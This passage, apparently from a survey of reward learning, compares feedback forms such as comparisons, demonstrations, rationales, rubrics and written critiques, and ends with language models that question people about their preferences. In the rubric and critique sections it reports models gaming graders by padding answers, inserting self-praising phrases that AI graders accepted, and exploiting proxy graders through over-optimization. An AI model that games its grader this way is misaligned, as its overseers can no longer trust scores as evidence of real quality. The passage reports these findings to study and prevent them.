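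In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved a result that at first seems to conflict with this: the full set of possible comparisons leaves less ambiguity about the reward than the full set of demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. They measure ambiguity as the volume of the set of reward weights that fit every signal so far. Their setting is machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the objective selects signals to convey it.

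Suppose three routes, A, B and C, start from the same point, and the true reward ranks A above B and B above C. A demonstration of A shows the learner that A is at least as good as B and C. More demonstrations will never reveal whether B is better than C, because a perfect demonstrator takes neither. Comparisons can establish all three facts, but only one at a time. One demonstration therefore gives the learner more information than one comparison (two facts instead of one, or 999 instead of one if there are 1,000 routes), but the full set of comparisons gives more than any number of demonstrations.

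The order of B and C matters when A is unavailable. It also matters for language models, because reinforcement learning has to score the answers a model currently produces, and few of those may be as good as an expert's.

Corrections are limited for a similar reason. The corrected route and the original start at the same place, so corrections can't rank routes with different starting points. An emergency stop compares a route only with a shortened version of itself. The proofs assume error-free answers and exclude special cases in which the weaker form already implies every comparison.

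Larian and colleagues also measured ambiguity in one small grid with two features, using between 1 and 20 randomly chosen queries. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of queries. Comparisons came close from about 15 queries onwards but never left less ambiguity than demonstrations, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more remaining. In that test, the advantage of comparisons would appear only with more than 20 queries.

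A further theorem generalizes the accuracy-and-length problem by showing that even unlimited feedback of every kind within one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if that environment never separates the features that matter. Larian and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that first picks environments that complement each other and then picks queries within them. They tested it on 50 layouts of a plain grid and 50 of a world with lava, holding back ten of each.

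With well-chosen layouts, every form of feedback led to zero loss on the held-back plain grids and near-zero loss on the lava ones. The same number of queries spread evenly across layouts did worse. Weaker forms of feedback needed more layouts. In the lava world, emergency stops needed an average of 12 and demonstrations 5.5. When queries were spread evenly in that world, emergency stops did better than comparisons, because the stops clustered just before the lava, while two random routes seldom differed in whether they touched it. In this experiment, the choice of layouts mattered more than the form of feedback. However, the algorithm used the true reward to choose the layouts, and an ordinary learner does not have access to it.

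### When the person makes mistakes

All of those results depend on error-free answers, and people are not equally reliable at every form. Someone who can't park well may still easily recognise a well-parked car. But researchers have tended to use one fixed β, often 1, for all forms. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the learner estimates β separately for each form, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

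The researchers estimated β with a calibration test. They gave a person a known reward function, asked for comparisons or demonstrations that served it, and found the β that made those answers most probable. In simulated grid worlds, the learner saw five answers for each of four known reward functions, then tried to infer an unknown reward function from five more answers.

The fitted β led to much better results than the default when the simulated person was error-prone. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low, because it made the learner trust mistakes, while a low value only made it cautious. Suppose a person wrongly picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 1, and the learner is comparing the true reward with one that swaps the two values. The mistake shifts the odds towards the wrong reward by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, and by about 148 to 1 at β = 5.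 Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer without a good estimate should guess low.

They also found that the most informative form depends on β. Even when the person was equally reliable at every form, demonstrations carried the most information at high β, but comparisons carried more at low β. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and four equally likely hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives a reward of 1 to a different answer and 0 to the rest, so 96 of the answers get no reward under any hypothesis. For a comparison, the learner shows the two answers rewarded by two of the hypotheses.

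| Reliability of the person | Gain from one demonstration | Gain from one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| High (β = 10) | 1.99 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Low (β = 2.2) | 0.09 bits | 0.27 bits |

The reliable person demonstrates the best answer almost every time, which leaves the learner almost certain which hypothesis is true. The unreliable person demonstrates one of the 96 worthless answers 89% of the time, and the learner learns nothing about the hypotheses from those. A comparison excludes the worthless answers, so even an unreliable person chooses between two answers that bear on the hypotheses.

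This weakens the rule of starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons. If the person is bad at demonstrating, the learner may do better with comparisons from the start, but identifying such cases requires a reasonable estimate of β.

People also make systematic errors, and a single number, β, can only partly account for them. Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers who neglected the future, who attended only to the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not the third. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than a learner that knew the exact bias.

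Their study with real people had only seven participants, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, so participants made more errors in demonstrations than in comparisons. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which form to request. The experiment confirms that a learner should allow for bad controls, but it can't establish how reliable people are at the two forms in ordinary use.

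### Six forms side by side

The broadest comparison is by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten simulated environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. Programs with access to the true reward, or to agents already trained on it, generated six forms of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10 of short clips;
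- comparisons of two clips;
- demonstrations by a trained agent;
- corrections, in which a trained agent replayed a clip from the same starting point and did better;
- descriptions, which gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons of two such groups.

For each form, the researchers trained a reward model on a dataset of about 10,000 items and then used it to train a new agent. In three environments, some of the forms produced agents as good as the ones that had supplied the feedback. In other environments, including those with a swimming robot and a four-legged one, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best with the swimming robot. At least one other form usually matched or beat ordinary comparisons.

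The researchers then added random noise of similar size to every form. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. The effect on the final agents was less consistent, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise stopped the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences between clips.

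A reward model's agreement with the true reward again predicted the agent's final behaviour poorly. On a simulated humanoid, reward models that agreed only weakly with the true reward still produced nearly expert agents, while on the four-legged robot, reward models that agreed closely produced agents that performed poorly.

The success of descriptions is little evidence of how well they would work if people supplied them. A program created the descriptions by sorting the recorded situations and actions into 10,000 groups and labelling each with its average true reward. The learner therefore received a close approximation of the hidden reward at 10,000 points. No person could supply that, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. Their simulated comparison errors also made learning easier, because they fell mostly on pairs that were nearly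 tied, whereas a tired person can misclick even when one option is clearly better.

Combining the forms had mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models, both equally and with more weight on the more certain predictions. The combination matched the best single form on a simulated running robot but did no better than the average single form on a two-legged walker.

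Smaller combinations looked more promising in an earlier trial on the running robot, where every pair of forms without corrections did better than either form alone. Corrections were the weakest form and worsened the combinations that included them. The trial used a simpler set-up and only four training runs, so it is a reason to choose forms carefully rather than evidence for any particular pair.

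Averaging reward models is also a crude way to combine evidence. Under Jeon and colleagues' formula, a learner can multiply the probabilities of all the answers it has received, each with its own β, so unreliable forms count for less. Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of form can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have made a small correction probably thinks the robot was doing something seriously wrong.

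### Marks and scores on parts of a text

A single verdict loses more information when the answer is long. If a reader rejects a page of text because of one false sentence, a comparison records that the page was worse but not where or why. The reader could instead mark the sentence or score qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately.

A mark can resolve an ambiguity that a comparison does not. The uninformative pair in the accuracy-and-length example was a long accurate answer and a short inaccurate one. Suppose the short answer has four sentences, one of them false, and the learner asks which sentence counted most against it. A reader who cares about accuracy marks the false sentence 90% of the time. A reader who cares only about length has no reason to single out any sentence, so marks the false one 25% of the time. The comparison gives 0 bits of information about whether the reader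 cares about accuracy or length, but the mark gives 0.34 bits, without anyone having to find a better pair.

Separate scores for accuracy and length help a reward model recognise each quality, but they don't show how much the teacher cares about each one. Someone still has to set the weights, either by choosing them explicitly or by collecting overall judgments on answers where the qualities conflict.

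Wu and colleagues applied both ideas to language models in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Annotators marked faulty passages and labelled the type of fault, and separate reward models then scored the text for different types of fault. This showed that the approach was feasible with the language models of the time, which were far weaker than today's. The 2025 robot experiments support it only indirectly. They also used descriptions to score parts of the behaviour rather than whole clips, but Metz and colleagues leave language models to future work.

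Marks also depend on readers knowing why they reached their judgment. If a page seems unconvincing as a whole, a reader who has to mark something may pick a sentence almost at random, and the learner will treat it as evidence. Letting readers mark nothing avoids this. Written reasons can explain what was wrong with a marked passage, but they take more time and are harder to interpret.

### Counting the effort

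None of the experiments by Jeon, Ghosal, Metz or Larian and their colleagues measured how long people take to give each form of answer. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 11 hours. At five minutes each, 10,000 demonstrations take more than 800 hours. Jeon and colleagues note that a learner can account for this time when it decides which form to request, for example by choosing the form expected to provide the most information per minute.

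In the example with 100 possible answers, a demonstration from the reliable person conveys about as much information as four comparisons, so it is the better choice if it takes less than four times as long. A demonstration from the unreliable person conveys only a third as much as a comparison, so it would have to take less than a third of the time. Demonstrations therefore suit tasks that people can do quickly and well, especially when the learner has learned little so far. Comparisons suit tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't easily produce one. They also suit the later stages of training, when the learner has to rank several acceptable answers.

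For long texts, most of the effort is reading. Ranking four answers can convey up to 4.6 bits, while judging them as two separate pairs takes the same reading and conveys at most 2. The advantage of ranking shrinks if the person orders the middle of the list carelessly. A reader who has already found a false sentence needs only a few more seconds to mark it. Correcting an answer makes sense when it is nearly right and the repair is short, but rewriting most of a page takes about as much work as writing a demonstration.

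People rating answers need to read only one at a time, so rating takes little effort when they share a stable standard, such as a marking scheme for school essays. Without a shared standard, some of the apparent differences in quality will be differences in how people use the scale.

Estimating β also takes effort. Ghosal and colleagues' simulated learner used 20 calibration answers for each form, then inferred the unknown reward from five more. That much calibration is reasonable for a team of annotators who will go on to label thousands of examples. But a surgeon with time for forty judgments would use half of them to calibrate a single form, so a deliberately low guess at β is probably better.

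## Asking for reasons and written feedback

When a teacher picks a long accurate answer over a short inaccurate one, the learner can't tell whether length or accuracy decided the choice, but a short explanation from the teacher could settle it. Suppose a teacher who cares about accuracy says "because it is accurate" 90% of the time, and a teacher who cares about length says so 10% of the time. The explanation then gives 0.531 bits of information about which quality the teacher cares about, as much as a comparison between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one.

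A stated reason for a judgment is called a *rationale*. The usual loss for comparisons can't use text directly, so a method has to turn the rationale into something that training can use. Some methods use the text to identify which features mattered, and some restrict the reward model to the stated reason. Others have people write their criteria in advance, or train a grader to write critiques like an expert's.

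### Naming the features that mattered

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked teachers to choose the option they preferred overall, say which they preferred on each feature, and describe in words which features had mattered. The reward model was a weighted sum of rewards for single features, so it could learn from a preference about colour alone in the same way as from a preference about the whole object. The training loss weighted overall and single-feature preferences equally, which worked best of the mixes the researchers tried.

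The method also uses what the description leaves out. If a teacher mentions only accuracy, the method treats length as irrelevant and creates a new training pair by swapping the two lengths. A long accurate answer that beat a short inaccurate one becomes a short accurate answer that beats a long inaccurate one. The accuracy-and-length data lacked this pair, and nobody had to judge it. When two options differ in six features and the teacher mentions one, swapping the other five in every possible combination yields 31 extra pairs.

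People may also leave a feature unmentioned because the two options were equal on it. Peng and colleagues therefore swapped only the values that appeared in the pair, rather than trying every value the feature could take. Swapping equal values changes nothing and so does no harm, whereas trying every value would teach the learner that the feature never matters.

They tested the method on a game about choosing mushrooms, each described by six features such as colour, smell and weight. When a program gave perfect answers, the feature preferences and the swaps each produced a more accurate reward model from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, and using both worked best. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward, since that leaves the most features to rule out. In a second test, about booking flights, GPT-4 turned people's descriptions from an earlier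 study into lists of relevant features. The method again beat plain comparisons, even though the descriptions were messy.

The user study used the mushroom game. Each of 36 people answered 30 queries, five for each of six reward functions, in one of three groups of 12:

- one group only compared mushrooms;
- one compared mushrooms and also gave a preference on each feature;
- one did both of those and also described which features mattered.

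The third group's answers trained the most accurate reward models, especially when few features mattered. Peng and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers. Compared with the first group, the second found it harder to describe their preferences, felt more frustrated and took longer. The third group did not differ significantly from the first on any of these measures.

That last result is doubtful because the third group did everything the second did and also wrote a description, so they should have taken at least as long. With only 12 people per group, differences between participants may explain the pattern, and the study can't rule out a substantial burden. The participants could also see the reward function, and the researchers had trained them to calculate scores from it. The study therefore shows that people can report reasons they have been given, but it didn't test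 whether they can identify their own.

Swapping features is simple for mushrooms but much harder for text. Peng and colleagues give the example of swapping the toxicity of two passages without changing anything else.

### Restricting what the reward model can use

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, found a way to do without the swaps. A frozen language model converts the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward model represents the robot's behaviour as a vector too, and the method splits that vector into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it. Each part contributes its own share of the reward, r₁ for the reason and r₂ for the rest. The main terms of the loss are

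loss = −log logistic(r₁(chosen) − r₁(rejected)) + λ × (r₂(chosen) − r₂(rejected))²

The first term is the usual loss, but only the part of the reward that matches the reason can reduce it. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes any difference in the rest of the reward. A third term prevents the part that matches the reason from becoming the entire reward.

In a simplified version of the accuracy-and-length example, the reward for accuracy is a, the reward for length is b, and the teacher gives accuracy as the reason. The ordinary loss is the same, about 0.05, for a = 3 with b = 0 and for a = 0 with b = 3. With λ = 1, the loss is still about 0.05 for the first pair but rises to 9.7 for the second.

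Hwang and colleagues also tried a looser constraint, which lets the rest of the reward differ between the two behaviours as long as the reason accounts for more of the difference. A third method used the reason only as an extra label. It added a second loss to the ordinary one, under which the chosen behaviour should also match the reason better than the other does. They adapted this from Peng and colleagues' method, but couldn't use its swapping step because they had no hand-built features.

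In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the researchers then swapped the colours. In another test, they swapped background colours that had matched the preference labels. They also tested the reward model on a related task for which it had received no labels. The table shows the share of new pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

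| Use of the reason | Picking up a cube, colours swapped | The same, from camera images | Pushing past a wall, backgrounds swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Extra label | 62.0% | 29.0% | not reported | 55.3% |
| Strict constraint | 82.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% | 66.3% |
| Looser constraint | 63.3% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 62.7% |

A score far below 50% means that the reward model had learned to rely on colour and chose the wrong answer as a result. The extra label helped little in these tests, probably because it shows that size matters but doesn't train the model to stop using colour. Both the strict constraint and the swaps used by Peng and colleagues use the reason to rule out the alternatives.

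The strict version did best where one reason explained every choice, while the looser one did better in the background test, where the reasons varied from pair to pair. Neither always helped. When the model learned four cube tasks together, for example, the strict version scored 86.0% on pulling a cube, compared with 90.7% without reasons.

On the picking task, adding reasons to 200 pairs improved accuracy more than collecting 2,000 pairs without reasons. Accuracy rose from 57.3% with 200 pairs to 69.3% with 2,000 when no reasons were given, and from 73.3% to 91.3% when they were. On a placing task, reasons helped less, and 200 pairs with reasons did slightly worse than 2,000 without. Teachers may not need to explain every choice. On the picking task, accuracy with 1,000 pairs was 78.3% when a quarter of them had reasons and 82.0% when all did.

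In the tests that included the new task, accuracy under changed conditions also correlated closely with how often the trained robots succeeded (0.92). By contrast, ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict the robots' behaviour in Tien and colleagues' tasks.

Programs supplied every choice and every reason in these experiments. In the cube tasks, the program always gave the same true reason, that the cube was larger. In the tasks with varied reasons, it sometimes named a secondary factor, to imitate a person who doesn't always cite the main one. When the same reason was phrased 16 different ways, the strict version's accuracy on the picking task rose slightly. But nobody tested reasons that were systematically misleading, and Hwang and colleagues say their method assumes reasons are reliable.

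### Writing the criteria in advance

A rationale explains one choice after the fact. A *rubric* lists what should count before anyone has seen the answers, and a model can then apply it to thousands of them. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, each criterion has a weight, and a judge checks an answer against one criterion at a time. The score is typically

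score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight lowers the score when an answer meets it. A rubric for the accuracy-and-length problem could give accuracy a weight of 9 and leave length out, so the learner wouldn't have to infer the objective.

Good rubrics tend to be specific. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that using one generic list of criteria for every prompt worked worse than writing a list for each, because the generic list missed what particular prompts required. Language models wrote those rubrics, and they wrote better ones when given a reference answer. If people write them instead, a separate rubric for each prompt quickly adds up to a lot of work.

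Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared training a 7-billion-parameter model on rubrics written by people with training it on AI-written rubrics or on a single overall score from an AI judge. The human-written rubrics averaged 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for science and mathematics. The win rates in the table are based on other AI models' judgments, and the last column adjusts for answer length.

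| Training signal | General prompts | Science prompts | AlpacaEval, a public test | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0% | 31.9% | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| One overall score from an AI judge | 51.3% | 44.0% | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| AI-written rubrics | 52.8% | 46.4% | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics plus criteria added during training | 68.2% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 30.4% |

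Human-written rubrics clearly beat AI-written ones on raw win rates, but adjusting for length eliminated their gain over the starting model on AlpacaEval. Much of that gain may have come from the model learning to write more. Rezaei and colleagues observe that rubrics mostly list what a good answer contains and rarely list what it should avoid, so a longer answer has more chances to score.

In the paper's chemistry example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this earns full marks whether it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility or the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The paper also cites earlier work in which models learned to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and the AI grader often accepted these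 claims.

To fix this, they extend the rubric during training. At each step, an AI model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into about eight new criteria. They prove that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding the right criteria lowers that limit. The extended rubrics raised all the win rates, including the one adjusted for length. However, the new criteria and their weights came from the AI model and no person approved them, so they match the intended objective only as well as that model's judgment does.

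Graders also have to recognise when an answer meets a criterion. Rezaei and colleagues compared the marks a range of AI graders gave for individual criteria with people's marks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the graders averaged 0.81 on general prompts and 0.77 on expert ones.

Rezaei and colleagues didn't train on human comparisons, so their results can't show whether rubrics work better. The most direct test of the two methods is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), though it covers only judging answers, not training on the judgments. In the study, 51 practising lawyers judged work on 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work for each task at three levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less thorough, precise and nuanced. The lawyers alternated between scoring the work on one task against a rubric written by legal experts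 and comparing the work on the next in pairs.

In comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-quality work 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher only 54.2% of the time, barely above chance. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes, and a typical rubric score took 4.7. Yang and colleagues found that, on single criteria, about three-quarters of the contrasts between quality levels were ties, so most criteria did not separate better work from worse. These rubrics may have measured something other than the qualities the instructions varied.

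The better work was usually longer, which again complicates the result. Yang and colleagues had the lower-quality work rewritten to reverse which was longer, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Removing that share would leave a win rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%, although they made no such adjustment for the rubrics. They caution that in legal work extra length may reflect real quality, such as attention to unusual cases.

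Experts often disagree about which answer is better, whatever method they use. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, a lawyer matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and agreement was higher on law than on the arts. An AI system trained on those judgments to write rubrics could predict the preferred report in 65.7% of new cases. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for such a system, but that is probably too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, so a system that always chose the report most experts preferred would match an individual expert about 86% of the time.

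### Teaching a grader from written critiques

An expert's critique of a whole answer can cover things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but experts can't critique each of the hundred thousand answers a model may produce in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to make do with a small number of critiques by using them to improve a *proxy reward*, a cheap grader that stands in for the expert during training.

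A stronger AI model took the place of a human expert, writing a detailed critique of each answer and then a score out of 100. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. The proxy grader was the same model as the one being trained.

A model that trains against an imperfect grader improves at first and then begins to exploit the grader's mistakes. *Over-optimization* is training past the point where the expert's opinion of the answers stops improving. Ye and Benton's loop tries to stop there:

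1. Train the model against the proxy grader.
2. Check a small batch of answers with the expert, and stop when the expert's scores fall.
3. Collect new critiques of the model's current answers.
4. Update the proxy grader with those critiques and resume training.

They measured success by the share of a performance gap that each method recovered:

gap recovered = (final score − starting score) / (best achievable score − starting score)

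The expert model gave all the scores. To find the best achievable score, the researchers trained directly on the expert's scores for up to about 100,000 answers. This raised scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy grader with the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Improving the writing prompt, with no training | 0% | 25% |
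| Rubric in the grader's prompt | up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader, smaller budgets | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the rubric version, the expert model read ten graded answers alongside the proxy's grades for them, and wrote a rubric to correct the proxy where its grades differed. The method generated 10 or 20 such rubrics, kept the three that agreed best with the expert on 800 or more other answers, and averaged their scores. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing between rubrics and watching for over-optimization, and very little into writing them. Nearly all the improvement came from the first rubric rather than later updates. For Haiku 4.5, the rubrics did no better than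 the plain proxy, which was already a fairly good grader.

Showing the grader a few complete critiques as examples mostly failed. It worked only for the stories, when each prompt had its own examples, and recovered about 35% of the gap in that case.

Ye and Benton went further by fine-tuning the grader to reproduce the expert's whole critique and score, then updating it with new critiques at fixed intervals. The grader needed thousands of critiques at the start, because training on a small number made it agree with the expert less than before. When they restarted the story model from scratch, graders trained on later rounds of feedback could guide it to the best score, but the grader trained only on feedback on the earliest answers could not.

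Graders learned mostly from the written critiques. A grader trained only on critiques, without scores, recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as one trained on both. A grader trained only on scores led to over-optimization within 200 training steps every time, even with far more data. However, the critique-trained grader wrote out an assessment before giving a score, while the score-only grader produced a number directly. Part of the benefit may have come from reasoning before scoring, and the experiment can't separate that from the information in the critiques.

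Ye and Benton tested two ways of choosing which answers an expert should critique: picking those on which the grader's own grades varied most, and picking those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither improved the grader's agreement with the expert more than random choice did. Two rubrics written from the same answers differed more than the two selection methods did. They tested only graders that learned from prompts, with a pool of about 100 answers.

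A human expert might be harder to copy than the AI expert, which followed one fixed set of instructions and whose scores for the same story usually varied by only 4 or 5 points. The AI expert also judged the final results, so the experiment can't show that people would like the stories better. The experiment covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Even with a saving of 20 times, a person would need 500 hours to write the 3,000 critiques that started the smallest fine-tuning run, at ten minutes each.

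### When the stated reason is not the real one

People often don't know why they chose something. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the rightmost pair and said they chose it for its quality. A model that took such explanations literally would learn an objective that had nothing to do with the choices.

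Reasons that people misreport are still informative, but only if the learner accounts for how people distort them. Suppose teachers who care about length say "accurate" 60% of the time because it sounds like a better reason, and teachers who care about accuracy say it 95% of the time. Over ten choices, a teacher who cares about length will typically say "accurate" six times and "longer" four times. A learner that assumes both kinds of teacher name their real reason 90% of the time will conclude, at odds of 81 to 1, that this teacher cares about accuracy. A learner that uses the true rates will conclude, at odds of about 260 to 1, that the teacher cares about length.

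None of the experiments on reasons tested whether the reasons people give are what led them to their verdicts. Peng and colleagues told participants what to value, and Hwang and colleagues generated reasons from the true reward. In Ye and Benton's experiment, a grader could recover an AI expert's scores from its critiques about as well as if the grader had seen the scores, but people's comments may be less closely tied to their verdicts. Rubric marks can also justify a verdict the grader has already reached. Yang and colleagues cite research on the *halo effect*, in which a grader's overall impression influences the marks for separate criteria.

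When a person's stated reason conflicts with their choice, either may be the better guide to what the person wants. If a lawyer prefers the longer of two memos but would say, on reflection, that length shouldn't count, the stated criterion is closer to what the lawyer wants. But an experienced lawyer might also recognise a persuasive argument without being able to say what makes it persuasive, and a model that relied on the lawyer's explanation would miss that knowledge.

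Another comparison can help tell these cases apart. If a teacher says they chose an answer for its accuracy, the learner can ask them to choose between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. Choosing the accurate answer supports the stated reason. If the teacher chooses the long one, that choice conflicts with the reason, and someone can ask which of the two the teacher stands by. These checks add to the work of collecting each reason, but they may still be practical if reasons are needed on only a quarter of the pairs, as in Hwang and colleagues' simulations.

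## Models that ask people questions in ordinary language

When someone picks a long, accurate answer over a short, inaccurate one, the obvious way to find out why is to ask them. Until recently, software could ask only questions its designers had prepared, such as which of two listed options a person preferred or how they would rate something on a scale. A language model can write a question about anything and base the next one on the reply, so it can ask about features that its designers didn't think of.

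Li, Tamkin and colleagues named this approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). One of their examples is a reader who says they enjoy articles about tennis. The reader might follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. A few labelled tennis articles may not reveal which, but a single question probably would.

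### Predicting from a transcript

GATE requires no training and has no separate reward model. It has four steps:

1. A prompt describes the task to a language model, shows it the conversation so far and tells it to write the most informative question that a non-expert could easily answer.
2. The person replies at whatever length they like.
3. The first two steps repeat until time runs out.
4. A language model reads the transcript along with a new case, such as a headline, and estimates the probability that this person would say yes to it.

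The prompt requests an informative question, but nothing in the system calculates information gain.

In the final version of their study, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of question: open questions (such as "What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them?"), yes-or-no questions, and made-up cases for the person to judge. They had also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but the model repeated itself or followed the latest remark and lost track of the task.

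The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting data. Each of 388 people spent up to five minutes on one task with one method. GPT-4 wrote the questions and, depending on the task, predicted which of 16 articles a person would want to read, in which of 28 situations they would accept stealing a loaf of bread, or which of 54 strings they would accept as an email address. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions. On the article task, others labelled existing articles.

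The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a yes at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score rose after each minute and took the area under the resulting curve, which favours methods that learn quickly.

Open questions did significantly better than every alternative on articles and emails, and about as well as written paragraphs on the moral task. Some of this advantage came from speed. GATE tended to improve early and then level off, so the gains were not always significant when the researchers compared only the final scores after five minutes. The email result also partly reflects a weak baseline. Written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information about the person did, and among GATE's three kinds of question, only invented cases were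 significantly better than no information.

A written description can mislead. One participant wrote in their paragraph that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted an address ending in .edu. They probably had familiar addresses in mind and did not think of universities. A question about a .edu address could have revealed the gap before the model relied on the rule. People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. On a seven-point scale, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

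Questions can be misunderstood too. Another participant answered "no" when GPT-4 asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, then accepted user@domain.edu. Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise, but "no" could also have meant that a period was optional. GPT-4 still predicted that the participant would accept the address, while GPT-4o, a newer model the researchers tried on the same transcripts, predicted that they would reject it. With GPT-4o making the predictions, open questions remained ahead on articles but fell behind on emails.

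Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and answering yes-or-no questions or responding to invented cases tended to be easier. But a model can waste their time by dwelling on one topic. Mixtral, an open model that otherwise did about as well as GPT-4, learned that one person liked post-apocalyptic fiction and kept asking about it. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running might build resilience for emergencies.

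### Calculating the question, then putting it into words

A system that tracks its own uncertainty should be less likely to get stuck on one topic. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined a language model with the older method of choosing questions by information gain. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
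2. The system keeps a probability distribution over how much the person values each feature. The distribution starts out wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. It considers every question that sets one pair of features against another and picks the one with the highest information gain. With ten features there are 45 possible pairs, and so 990 questions.
4. GPT-4 turns the chosen question into ordinary language and invents an example article for each side.
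5. The person chooses a side, and the system updates its distribution by Bayes' rule.

To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 identifies the features each one has, and the learned weights determine which should win.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN only on news articles. About 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. OPEN did best overall. With the same questions and answers, OPEN's weights predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript. When OPEN made the predictions, the comparisons it chose by calculation also worked better than ones GPT-4 had made up. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than OPEN's comparisons.

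OPEN's advantage over open questions therefore seems to come largely from how it uses the answers. An obvious next step is to combine open questions with explicit weights, but OPEN's update rule accepts only a choice between two options. Both studies also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a current model might make better use of a transcript.

The system also learned significantly less about people's preferences when they had to interpret the bare lists of features themselves. Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted people's choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. Asking people directly what matters most would therefore not have replaced the comparisons.

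OPEN can learn preferences only about the features on a fixed list. If GPT-4 listed accuracy but left out length, the system could never ask about length, and it would attribute choices people made because of length to accuracy. Someone who cares most about a feature near the bottom of GPT-4's ranking would also have to answer more questions before the weights reflected that preference. Handa and colleagues suggest letting the system add features during the conversation.

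### Learning what one person means by "respectful"

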